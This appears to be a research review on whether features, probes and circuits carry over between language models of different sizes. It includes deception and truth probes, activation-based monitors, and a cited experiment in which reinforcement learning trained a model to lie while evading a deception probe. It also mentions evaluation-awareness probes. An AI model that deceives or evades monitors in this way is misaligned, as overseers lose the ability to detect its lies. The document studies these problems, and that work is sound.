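*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects to the contrast between local and global. The local score that survived correction ignores distances, while the global scores that fell depend on them, so distance might explain the difference. The paper tests this with a global score that ignores distances. For each model, all n inputs are joined into a minimum spanning tree, the network of n − 1 links with the shortest total length. The score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.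 In the six-word example, each tree has five links. Both trees contain the three links within the pairs, and both join the flowers to the vehicles, so the score is 0.8 if the flower–vehicle link connects the same two words in both trees and 0.6 otherwise.

This score also rose with capability after correction, and across the 204 pairs of models it had a rank correlation of 0.97 with nearest-neighbor overlap. Part of that correlation follows from how the two measures are defined, because a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbor, and these links make up at least half of the tree.

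Their test of distances is more informative. You and colleagues kept the same links, put the two models' distances on a common scale, and reduced the credit for each link according to how much its length differed between the models. They varied the penalty from mild to severe. A link that is 0.50 long in one model and 0.55 in the other gets 91 percent of full credit at the mildest setting, 39 percent at the next and almost nothing after that. A harsher penalty necessarily lowers the scores, but it also flattened their rise with capability, for both local and global links. More capable models are more alike in which items they link, but there is much less evidence that they are more alike in how close the linked items are. The test used the same 1,024 captions and images, so the objection about coarse neighbors applies here too.

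A developer's monitor might flag a request if its activations are within a set distance of those of known harmful requests. Harmful requests may well form a similar group in the next model, but the developer would have to work out the right distance again.

### What the activations represent

Even if models agree on which inputs are neighbors, that doesn't settle what their activations are about. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, base this objection on a problem Fodor raised about the mind. A mental state that usually occurs when someone sees a dog may also occur when they see a horse in poor light, and correlation alone can't determine whether the state means "dog" or "dog, or horse in poor light". One influential answer is that the meaning depends on the state's function, including what the rest of the system does with it. Landau and Keren draw on the philosopher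 Nicholas Shea, who holds that such functions can come from learning as well as from evolution, so a trained network could have them.

On this account, researchers who want to know what a model represents have to find out which later components use an activation and how it affects whether the model succeeds at a task. Similarity scores don't measure that. If two models both have a direction that responds to deceptive text, a high similarity score wouldn't show whether those directions track lies or stories about liars.

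*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Landau and Keren, 2026) makes a different objection. It accepts that embeddings from different kinds of data align, but finds the Platonic interpretation unmotivated. It argues that reality in that interpretation consists of events, which aren't representations, so representations can't converge on them. Landau and Keren allow for a more modest reading, in which models trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures. That reading is enough for a forecast about the next model, provided the forecaster specifies which structures.

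### Matching features between models

The scores so far describe whole layers, but a safety researcher usually wants to find one particular feature. In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders for two Google models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, the second about four times the size of the first. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with the feature in the other whose activations correlated with it most. They then measured how well the two sets of feature directions lined up using SVCCA, which searches for the best-correlated combinations of directions.

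The match was best in the middle of the networks, where layer 14 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger one scored 0.73. Early layers scored about 0.35, and most random pairings scored below 0.02. RSA gave a much lower peak of 0.22 for the same pairs, so the choice of score matters here too. This evidence isn't enough to support Son and colleagues' suggestion that practitioners could build interpretability tools on the small model and use them unchanged on the large one. The two models' activations have different lengths, so a steering direction from one can't be added to the other without some translation. Both models also come from the same developer and family, which makes the comparison easier than one between distant generations.

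In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single SAE on four models of about a billion parameters from different developers. Each model had its own encoder into the shared dictionary and its own decoder out of it. Training rewarded reconstructing one model's activations from another model's features, so that the dictionary would translate between models. The shared dictionary explained 96.6 percent as much of the variance as separate dictionaries did, and the researchers could use it with one model at a time.

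Training rewarded sharing, so some of this agreement was bound to appear. As a fairer test, Ognev and colleagues froze the dictionary and added models that had not been used to build it, training only a new encoder and decoder for each. Qwen3.5-2B reached 97 percent of the quality it got with a dictionary trained for it alone, even though three of every four of its blocks use a different kind of attention. An instruction-tuned version of one of the original models and a model from an unrelated laboratory did as well with the frozen dictionary as with their own.

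This is good evidence that a developer can reuse feature descriptions from older models and save much of the work of labeling a new one. Reusing them requires the new model's activations, so the method can't give a forecast before training. A frozen dictionary also has no entry for a concept that only the new model has. Even the dedicated dictionaries explained only about 83 percent of the variance on average, and something new could be in the rest. Ognev and colleagues worked only with small models and trained the dictionary only on English educational text. The models shared it about as well on Wikipedia articles, which its training text did not include. But the researchers' results for reconstructing one model's activations from another's changed when they used middle layers instead of late ones.

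### Dictionaries that differ for the same model

Researchers need to check whether a feature reappears in a second dictionary for the same model before attributing its absence from another model to a difference between the two, because often it does not reappear. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders (SAEs) that differed only in their random starting points. SAEs with 131,000 entries each, trained for part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30 percent of their features.

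In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the small model Pythia-70M, three at each of three limits on the number of features an SAE could use per token. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training text and compared each SAE with one trained on 500 million tokens.

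| Study and model | What differed | Features that matched |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | Random starting point | 30% |
| Lim and colleagues, Pythia-70M, 64 features per token | Random starting point | 64% |
| The same, 128 features per token | Random starting point | 56% |
| The same, 256 features per token | Random starting point | 3% |
| Ghosh and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B | 5 million tokens | 2% |
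| The same | 50 million tokens | 29% |

The studies define a match in slightly different ways, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. In the Gemma experiments, an older type of SAE had higher match rates, at 28 and 47 percent. The SAEs trained on less text still reconstructed the activations almost as well as the one trained on the full dataset. A developer could therefore have two dictionaries that reconstruct activations about equally well but differ in most of their entries. One of the weaker matches in Ghosh and colleagues' work paired a feature for medical words with one for mathematical expressions and code.

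Gerasimov and colleagues, whose work Ghosh and colleagues review, offer an explanation that also fits the high SVCCA scores between the two Gemma models. The unstable features cluster in small subspaces that reappear from run to run. Two dictionaries can represent the same subspace using different directions, and SVCCA ignores that difference because it compares the best-matching combinations of directions. This resembles weak universality in the small networks, where the same general method recurred with different components. It suggests that a forecast about the next model should be about a region of related concepts rather than a single dictionary entry.

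Lim and colleagues found that researchers can often predict which features will reappear in other dictionaries without training those dictionaries. Six simple statistics from one training run separated stable from unstable features with an AUROC of 0.87. The best single predictor of stability was having many close neighbors in the dictionary, although the researchers had expected isolated features to be more stable. A rule fitted on Pythia-70M worked almost as well on Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters. On GPT-2 small, it did worse than chance until the researchers rescaled the statistics for that model, which raised the AUROC to 0.77. Other types of sparse autoencoder may need a different rule.

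### The same feature, used differently

Even when a feature reappears with the same meaning, the new model may use it differently. In the shared dictionary, scores for how well a description fitted the texts that activate a feature correlated at around 0.9 between models. Scores for whether steering with the feature changed the output as described correlated at only 0.37 to 0.46, depending on how the researchers had chosen the description. Steering the same feature did shift all four models toward the same concept, but steering features that detect particular tokens did not. Ognev and colleagues conclude that the models' functional alignment is partial.

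Koepke and colleagues cite studies by Smith and colleagues and by Kumar and colleagues in which models behaved alike although their internal representations did not align. Low similarity between a new model's representations and the previous model's is therefore weak evidence that the new model will behave differently. High similarity is also weak evidence that it will behave the same. A developer who has found a feature for flattery in the current model has good reason to look for one in the next, but would need a new steering experiment to learn how much the next model's flattery depends on it.

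## Whether larger models represent concepts more linearly and abstractly

It would be easier to find a flattery feature in the next model if stronger models represented concepts more simply than weaker ones. There is some evidence that they do. According to the linear representation hypothesis, language models represent many concepts as directions in activation space. In the vectors that models assign to words, for example, the difference between "king" and "queen" is roughly parallel to the difference between "man" and "woman", so one direction represents gender.

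The claim about scale is that as models grow, a concept becomes easier to read along a single direction, and that direction generalizes better, so that a probe fitted on one topic also works on others. The first can hold without the second, for instance if a model has one direction for true statements about cities and an unrelated one for true statements about arithmetic. Developers who want to detect lies need both, because they can't collect examples of every kind of lie in advance. Most studies of this question test the concept of truth.

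### True and false statements in LLaMA-2

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) compared Meta's LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. It used simple true and false statements, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China," about facts the models had very probably learned. Some datasets covered cities, the meanings of Spanish words, or which of two numbers is larger. Others added "not" to the statements or joined two of them with "and" or "or".

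Negation helps to separate truth from plausibility. After the words "The city of Paris is not in", the 70B model assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, although it would make the sentence false. The correlation between truth and the probability this model assigned was 0.95 for statements about Spanish words and −0.89 for their negated versions.

Marks and Tegmark plotted the activations for statements of the form "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y". In the 7B model, the statements clustered by surface properties, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true statements separated from false ones, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". In the 70B model, the direction was the same for both. They suggest that small models represent surface properties and large ones represent more abstract concepts, possibly including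 truth. Models in between may represent something intermediate, such as how closely "Beijing" and "China" are associated.

*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) later tested how well the wording alone predicts whether a statement is true. A classifier that sees only the words does little better than guessing on most of these truth datasets, so the vocabulary can't explain most of the probes' success. But a classifier trained on "larger than" statements gets every "smaller than" statement wrong, presumably because it learns that sentences with the bigger number first are true. The opposite directions in the 13B model may come from a similarly simple feature.

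Probes also transferred better between topics in larger models. In the two larger models, probes trained on both kinds of number comparison correctly labeled more than 95 percent of the statements about Spanish words.

Marks and Tegmark then intervened on these two models using a direction calculated as the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. They added this direction while the model judged a false statement about a Spanish word, and subtracted it while the model judged a true one. In the table, a score of 0 means the model's judgment didn't change, and a score of 1 means the model treated the false statement as true, or the reverse, with its usual confidence.

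| Text used to find the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Both number comparisons | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The direction from number comparisons had a much larger effect on Spanish words in the 70B model, as we would expect if that model has a more general representation of truth. The directions from cities already worked at 13B and did not improve at 70B. The direction in the last row came from text with no factual claims, in which the final token was either the most likely one or the hundredth most likely. It still changed the models' judgments considerably, so the effect of the other directions may come partly from plausibility. Three sizes from one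 family are also weak evidence of a trend.

### Concepts are easier to read in larger models

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, tested whether larger models represent concepts more linearly, using 20 models from five families with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They built six datasets, on truth, sycophancy, policy violations, harmful requests, jailbreaks and instructions hidden in documents. Each dataset consists of pairs of examples that differ only in the part that decides the label. For example, a true statement that a person served in the United States Army is paired with a false one that names the Marine Corps. They measured error as 1 − AUROC, so a perfect probe scores 0 and guessing scores 0.5.

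With a million labeled examples, the error on truth fell from 0.18 in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.056 in the largest. The seven sizes closely followed

E(N) = 0.15 / N^0.22

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Doubling the size removes about 14 percent of the error, and halving the error takes a model about 23 times as large. Larger models also need fewer labels. The 0.5B model needed 8,200 to get halfway from guessing to its lowest error, and the 72B model needed 240. With 1,000 labels, Wu and Wei's fitted formula gives an error of 0.32 for a 7B model and 0.18 for the 72B model.

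These figures come from a probe that reads every layer and every token. The error of an ordinary linear probe, which reads one direction at one layer, also followed a power law in model size, but the rate of improvement varied between families. Doubling the size removed 24 percent of the error in Qwen3.5 and only 7 percent in Ministral-3.

Part of this improvement may come from larger models having learned more facts, rather than from how they represent truth. A probe can't detect that someone served in the Army if the model never learned that fact. Marks and Tegmark reduced this problem by using easy statements. But the error also fell with model size on harmful requests, where obscure facts matter less, so factual knowledge probably doesn't explain the whole trend.

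For some concepts, probe accuracy stops improving beyond a fairly small model size. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) probed the Pythia models for which item the prompt had paired with a queried item. Accuracy was near chance at 160 and 410 million parameters, and between 0.65 and 0.71 at every size from 1 billion upward.

### Transfer between topics is less consistent

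Negation is the simplest test of whether larger models represent concepts more abstractly. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a very low bar. The probes succeeded on no topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-2-13B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in that model's instruction-tuned version. They also succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B, which is smaller than Llama-2-13B but newer, so size isn't the only factor.

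Some failures in smaller models may come from the choice of which layer to probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on plain statements about cities classified negated ones almost exactly backward, while probes in the middle layers classified them well. This happens because the model has one direction that tracks truth whatever the form of the sentence and another that reverses when the sentence contains "not". The reversing direction is stronger in early layers, the two are about equal around layer 12, and the general one is stronger after that. Bao and colleagues probed the 8B model at layer 12, so they may have underestimated it and exaggerated the 70B model's advantage.

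Even in good layers, the truth direction can fail to generalize to more complex statements or different prompts. Poulis and colleagues asked models to process statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on a two-city version scored 0.57 on these statements, while one trained on the five-city version scored 0.82. When the prompt asked whether a statement was correct, the truth direction for simple facts was almost perpendicular to the direction found without that question. The largest model in the study had 9 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether these problems disappear in larger models.

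Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. Probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth (definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked on the other four. They mostly failed on sycophantic lies, where the model changes its answer to match a user's stated belief, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In a similar test, probes scored 0.62 on the 70B chat model and 0.59 on an 8B one, so they did hardly better on a model almost nine times as large. They did better on the versions without post-training, at 0.74.

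A probe trained on all the kinds together, including sycophancy, did well on each of them. The model therefore has a general truth direction, but probes trained on narrower data don't find it. Steering along this direction made the model's answers slightly worse, while steering along directions for particular topics improved its confidence in correct answers. The general direction may be an example of information that a model contains but doesn't use.

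*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion after finding a cosine similarity below 0.5 between most pairs of probes from different question-answering datasets. But ordinary cosine similarity weights all directions equally, including those along which the activations hardly vary. Ying and colleagues found that this measure explained 56 percent of the variation in how well probes transfer, while a version that weights directions by how much the test data vary along them explained 98 percent.

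The clearest evidence against the second part comes from deception. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, used Google's Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and three datasets. In the first, the prompt instructed the model to answer truthfully or to lie. The second used role-play that required deception, and the third used answers that contradicted the model's apparent beliefs. Probes scored at least 0.98 within each dataset, but much worse between datasets:

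| Trained on, then tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies, role-play | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Instructed lies, contradicted beliefs | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Role-play, instructed lies | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Role-play, contradicted beliefs | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs, instructed lies | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Contradicted beliefs, role-play | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
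| Average | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Kumar concludes that different kinds of deception become more separate with scale, but this depends mainly on the largest model. The averages, which are simple means of the six rows, rise slightly up to 12B and then drop. Several scores are also far below 0.5, which means the probe ranks examples in reverse. As with "larger than" and "smaller than", the activations contain useful information, but the probe has the wrong sign.

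Kumar also rejects the idea of a single deception direction, because one dimension gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. But that was the dimension along which the activations vary most, which may not be the one that best separates lies from honest answers. The probes that scored 0.998 or more on instructed lies were ordinary linear classifiers, each of which uses a single direction.

*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) tested whether spam probes could detect text-message spam, which was not in their training data. The probes mostly did better on larger Qwen-3 models, though they did better on the 1.7B model than on the 4B one.

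### Why training might produce linear concepts

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, trace linear directions to the task of predicting the next word. A model turns a context d into a vector f(d) and has a vector g(y) for each word y. The probability of a word is proportional to exp(f(d)·g(y)), so

ln [p(king | d) / p(queen | d)] = f(d)·(g(king) − g(queen))

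The same formula holds for "man" and "woman". If the context leaves the person's gender open, and the odds of a man rather than a woman are the same for royalty as for everyone else, then the left side is the same for both pairs of words. The two difference vectors therefore have the same inner product with every such context vector, so they can't differ in any direction those context vectors span.

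In contexts that do settle the gender, the ideal odds are infinite, so training keeps increasing the inner product. In a simplified version of this problem, Jiang and colleagues prove that gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, turns the differences for all such pairs toward the same direction.

This argument doesn't involve model size, so we should expect linear concepts in small models too. Size could still matter indirectly, because the first step assumes that the model has learned the right odds, and the second is exact only after unlimited training. Larger and longer-trained models may come closer to both conditions. The argument concerns concepts that distinguish one next word from another. Truth is a property of a whole statement, so the argument doesn't directly explain a truth direction.

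Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, studied how the second part, generalization, develops during training. Their example has squares and circles that are either red or blue. Let u_red be the average activation for red squares minus the average for red circles, and let u_blue be the same difference for blue shapes. Their abstraction score α is the cosine similarity between the two. If a shape probe learns only from red examples, its error on blue ones is approximately

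Φ(−α‖u_blue‖ / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and σ is the spread of the blue activations along the probe. If ‖u_blue‖ is four times σ, the error is 2 percent when α is 1, 16 percent when α is 0.5 and 50 percent when α is 0.

For a network without nonlinearities, Yang and colleagues solved the training process exactly. With L hidden layers, the final score in the last one satisfies

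artanh α = (artanh α_in + L · artanh α_target) / (L + 1)

where α_in and α_target are the scores of the raw inputs and of the targets that the network learns to produce. Suppose the inputs have a score of 0 and the targets 0.6. One hidden layer then gives 0.33 and nine give 0.55, and no depth gives more than 0.6. Adding layers therefore helps only if the targets are more abstract than the inputs. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, although larger language models usually have more layers as well.

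The theory also gives a reason to doubt that longer training always helps, because the score can rise above its final value during training and then fall back. The predictions about depth held in small image networks, but nobody has tested the whole theory on language models of different sizes.

### Concepts that need more than one direction

The days of the week are the best-known exception to the rule that a model represents each concept as one direction. Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that the days lie on a circle in the activations of Mistral 7B, and that the model uses this circle to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

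If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle, projecting them onto the direction of Monday gives 1 for Monday and 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. This is enough to detect Monday, but distinguishing Tuesday from Sunday requires a second direction. Because the circle lies in a plane, two linear probes can read it together. The circle is therefore an exception to the idea that each concept has its own single direction, but a smaller problem for linear probing in general.

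It is not known whether larger models have more or fewer circular features. Engels and colleagues intervened on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, which are too close in size to show a trend. The circle of months in the toy word networks disappeared as width grew, but those networks did not use the circle for calculations.

### Using probes on stronger models

If concepts keep getting easier to read, current probing methods should work better on stronger models. Wu and Wei tested such a forecast by fitting their formulas to the smaller models in a family and predicting the probe error of the next larger one. The prediction was within 0.02 in 72 percent of cases and within 0.05 in 97 percent. They extrapolated a curve, as behavioral forecasters do, but fitted it to data from the models' activations. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) likewise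 reports a power law in model size for probes that detect whether a model recognizes a test.

Such a forecast covers new examples of the same kind as the training data, but it can fail badly elsewhere if the probe has learned only a correlate of the concept. In Kumar's dataset of instructed lies, the model answered correctly in 29 to 41 percent of the cases where the prompt told it to lie. The probes scored these cases almost the same as actual lies, so they may detect the instruction rather than the lie. A larger model may also represent such correlates more clearly, which would make it easier for a probe to learn a correlate instead of the concept.

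This could explain a result that at first seemed to reverse the trend. When Kumar asked the models to answer in eight styles, such as that of a pirate or of Shakespeare, probe performance dropped more on larger models, falling to chance on the 27B model. Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the average AUROC on the other four to 0.979 at 4B and 0.983 at 27B. The probes had failed because their training data was too narrow, and the information was still in the activations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a truth probe fitted in one context failed in another, while a probe trained on a mixture of contexts worked perfectly on the same activations.

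More varied training data would not help if a model learned to evade the probe. Kumar cites an experiment by Gupta and Jenner, who used reinforcement learning to reward a model for deceptive answers that a probe did not detect. The probe's scores fell to chance while the deception continued.

Before relying on a probe, developers can check whether it has learned a known correlate of truth. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses datasets in which the true statements are unlikely, contradict what the model's assigned character believes, or disobey an instruction. A probe that has learned to detect likelihood, the character's beliefs, or obedience instead of truth will give wrong answers on these datasets. Developers can run the same datasets on each new model, but this detects only the correlates that someone has already thought of.

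## Circuits compared across model sizes and training checkpoints

Probing studies compare what models represent. To test whether models also share computations, researchers look for the same circuit in models of different sizes and at different training checkpoints. They have studied the induction circuit most, because it is simple and appears in nearly every transformer with more than one layer.

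### How an induction head continues a sequence

Suppose a model has read "The Dursleys had a secret. The Durs" and has to predict the next token. If the text splits into eleven tokens, the previous-token head in the induction circuit leaves these records of what came before each one:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The | D | urs | leys | had | a | secret | . | The | D | urs |
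| Record | none | The | D | urs | leys | had | a | secret | . | The | D |

At position 11, the induction head finds its match for "urs" in the record at position 4. Suppose the match gets a score of 5 and the other ten positions get 0. The head turns the scores into proportions by exponentiating them, so position 4 receives

e⁵ / (e⁵ + 10) ≈ 148 / 158 ≈ 0.94

of the head's attention, and "leys" becomes the likely next token.

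The induction head can only search records that an earlier layer has written, so a one-layer transformer can't have this circuit. The rule works for any tokens, including meaningless ones. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues used this in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) to define induction heads in models too large to reverse-engineer. They showed each model a random sequence twice. During the repeat, they looked for heads that attend to the token that followed the current one the first time and make the model more likely to predict that token.

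This definition covers more than one mechanism. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2 can do the same job without records of previous tokens. In the example, an earlier head at position 11 would attend back to the first "urs" and copy its position number, 3. The induction head would then attend to the next position, 4.

### The claim about in-context learning

Researchers use "in-context learning" in two ways. Often it means few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt. Olsson and colleagues used it more broadly, to mean how much better a model predicts text when it has more preceding text to draw on. They scored this as the difference between the loss at the 50th token and at the 500th.

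They followed 34 models through training. In those with more than one layer, the difference grew abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed during the same period. The models also changed their predictions as one would expect if these heads were responsible. They got better at predicting the end of a repeated "The Dursleys" and worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in a passage that had so far mentioned only Mrs Dursley.

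Two things that happen together may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture. A head finds a match by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier one. They let each head blend the key of position j with the key of the position before it:

k′ⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

where s is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. A single layer can then form an induction head. One-layer models, which had never shown the abrupt improvement, now did, and deeper models showed it earlier. Their strongest evidence came from removing heads. In small models made only of attention layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the in-context learning.

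Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads may be responsible for most in-context learning in models of any size, but said the evidence was weaker for larger models. They didn't remove heads in their full-scale models and had only about 15 snapshots of each model's training. In a model with 13 billion parameters, they found heads that passed the random-token test and also performed more abstract tasks. One matched words in an English sentence with their French and German translations. Another gave about 65 percent of its attention to earlier examples of the right category in a made-up labeling task.

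The rest of the case for large models was extrapolated from small ones. Every measurement looked alike in both, so the simplest explanation was that the mechanism was the same too. Olsson and colleagues warned against relying too much on this inference because larger models have more heads, and other mechanisms might form in the same training window and have a larger effect.

### Function-vector heads and the loss of a role

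Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested the claim on few-shot learning in 12 models: seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four sizes of GPT-2, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues had discovered independently. Given a prompt such as "big → small, wet → dry, hot →", function-vector heads output a pattern of numbers that represents the task, here "give the opposite". The average of this output over many such prompts is called the function vector. If researchers add it to the model's activations, the model performs the task even when the prompt has no useful examples.

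To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts for the same task, and measured how much this raised the model's score for the correct answer:

S(head) = score with the head's output replaced − score on the shuffled prompt

In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both the top 2 percent by function-vector score and the top 2 percent on an induction test with repeated random tokens. In the others, the two groups overlapped by 5 to 15 percent. But a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95 percent of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked equally high on function-vector score.

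This overlap affected the removal experiments. Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of 1 to 20 percent of a model's heads with their averages, and tested the model on 19 tasks with ten examples in each prompt. Removing function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than removing induction heads did, and the difference was greater in larger models. Removing induction heads still reduced accuracy more than removing heads at random. Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the experiment, keeping the top function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and the top induction heads when they removed function-vector heads.

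| Heads removed | Effect on few-shot accuracy |
|---|---|
| Induction heads, sparing the top function-vector heads | About the same as random heads in models above 1 billion parameters |
| Function-vector heads, sparing the top induction heads | Still a large loss, which grows relative to the other with model size |

The two kinds of head mattered about equally only in the smallest model, which has 70 million parameters. A researcher who had studied that model alone would have wrongly expected that removing induction heads would severely impair few-shot learning in a 7-billion-parameter model. The larger model still has induction heads that copy repeated sequences. This is the clearest case so far of a mechanism that persists as models grow but loses its importance for a task.

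The result doesn't contradict Olsson and colleagues on their own measure, the difference in loss between early and late tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this difference more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap between the two effects shrank in larger models. So the measurements that looked the same at every model size were unsuitable for detecting a change in few-shot learning.

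The comparison may favor function-vector heads somewhat. Yin and Steinhardt selected them because their outputs improved answers on few-shot tasks, but selected induction heads by where they attend in random text. Using different tasks for selection and for the removal experiments reduces the problem. The trend with model size appeared only in the removal experiments, not in the scores themselves. The scores were very low in both the smallest Pythia model and Llama 2, and highest in Pythia's 1- and 1.4-billion-parameter models, which have unusually wide heads.

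### How the two kinds of head are related in training

Yin and Steinhardt also examined eight training checkpoints of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. Function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000, or 34 billion tokens, and continued to strengthen until the end of training. Many of them started with high induction scores, which declined as their function-vector scores rose. The researchers found no head that changed in the opposite direction.

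Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction, a simple copying rule, helps the model later develop a more powerful rule in some of the same heads. Alternatively, these heads may do both jobs at once, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention is spread more widely. Yin and Steinhardt consider this less likely, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still did a lot of damage. They had not tried the most direct test, suppressing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still form.

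Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated which training texts contribute most to induction heads, then retrained Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters with these texts removed or repeated. The texts, at most 10 percent of the total, were often highly repetitive, such as XML and LaTeX files. The heads formed later when these texts were removed and earlier when they were repeated, while removing or repeating random texts had no such effect. In-context learning improved or worsened along with the heads. This is better evidence of a causal link between the two than seeing them rise together, but it covers only small models, where Yin and Steinhardt also found that induction heads matter. The heads eventually reached similar scores in all versions, so the choice of texts affected when they formed more than whether they formed.

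### What stayed constant in Pythia, and what grew

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, reached a conclusion more encouraging for extrapolation. They searched for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout training, using four tasks easy enough for small models. One task was to complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" so that the second year was later than the first. Another, called indirect object identification, was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". For each model, checkpoint and task, they looked for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance.

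Models of different sizes learned each task after similar numbers of tokens, and the attention heads that the tasks rely on appeared at the same time or just before. Induction heads formed soon after 2 billion tokens in most models. Name-mover heads, which copy the right name into the answer, formed between 2 and 8 billion tokens. Beyond a certain size, larger models didn't learn faster, and the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned to identify the indirect object about as slowly as the 160-million-parameter model.

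Tigges and colleagues then checked whether the algorithm stayed the same, though only for indirect objects and only in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. It has three steps:

1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads detect that "John" has already occurred.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy "Mary" into the answer, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John".

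For each step, they measured how much of the relevant effect came from the expected heads. The share was usually above 50 percent, and above 70 percent for the last step, and it stayed stable through training in every model. But the 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit. The models also differed from GPT-2, where copy-suppression heads lower the score of the right name.

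However, the average number of components in a circuit correlated with model size, at 0.9 for the task with years, 0.72 for both indirect objects and subject–verb agreement, and 0.6 for pronouns. Larger models also have more heads, so these counts don't show whether circuits take up a larger share of the model. Still, researchers would need to find more components in a larger model, even if the algorithm is the same.

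Individual heads also changed roles. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped after 30 billion. The main successor head, which predicts the next item in a sequence such as Monday, Tuesday, lost that function near the end of training, just as another head six layers up took it over. The model's performance stayed steady throughout. Tigges and colleagues don't know how models compensate in this way, but a monitor tied to one of these heads would have failed while the model's behavior looked unchanged.

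### The same head in nine retrained copies

A difference between two models can come from their size or just from their random starting points. Trott separated the two with previous-token heads. He compared nine copies, identical except for their starting points, at each of four Pythia sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. For each head h, he calculated the average share of attention it gives to the token just before the current one:

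R(h) = [A(2,1) + A(3,2) + … + A(n,n−1)] / (n − 1)

where A(i,j) is the attention from token i to token j, and n is the length of the sentence.

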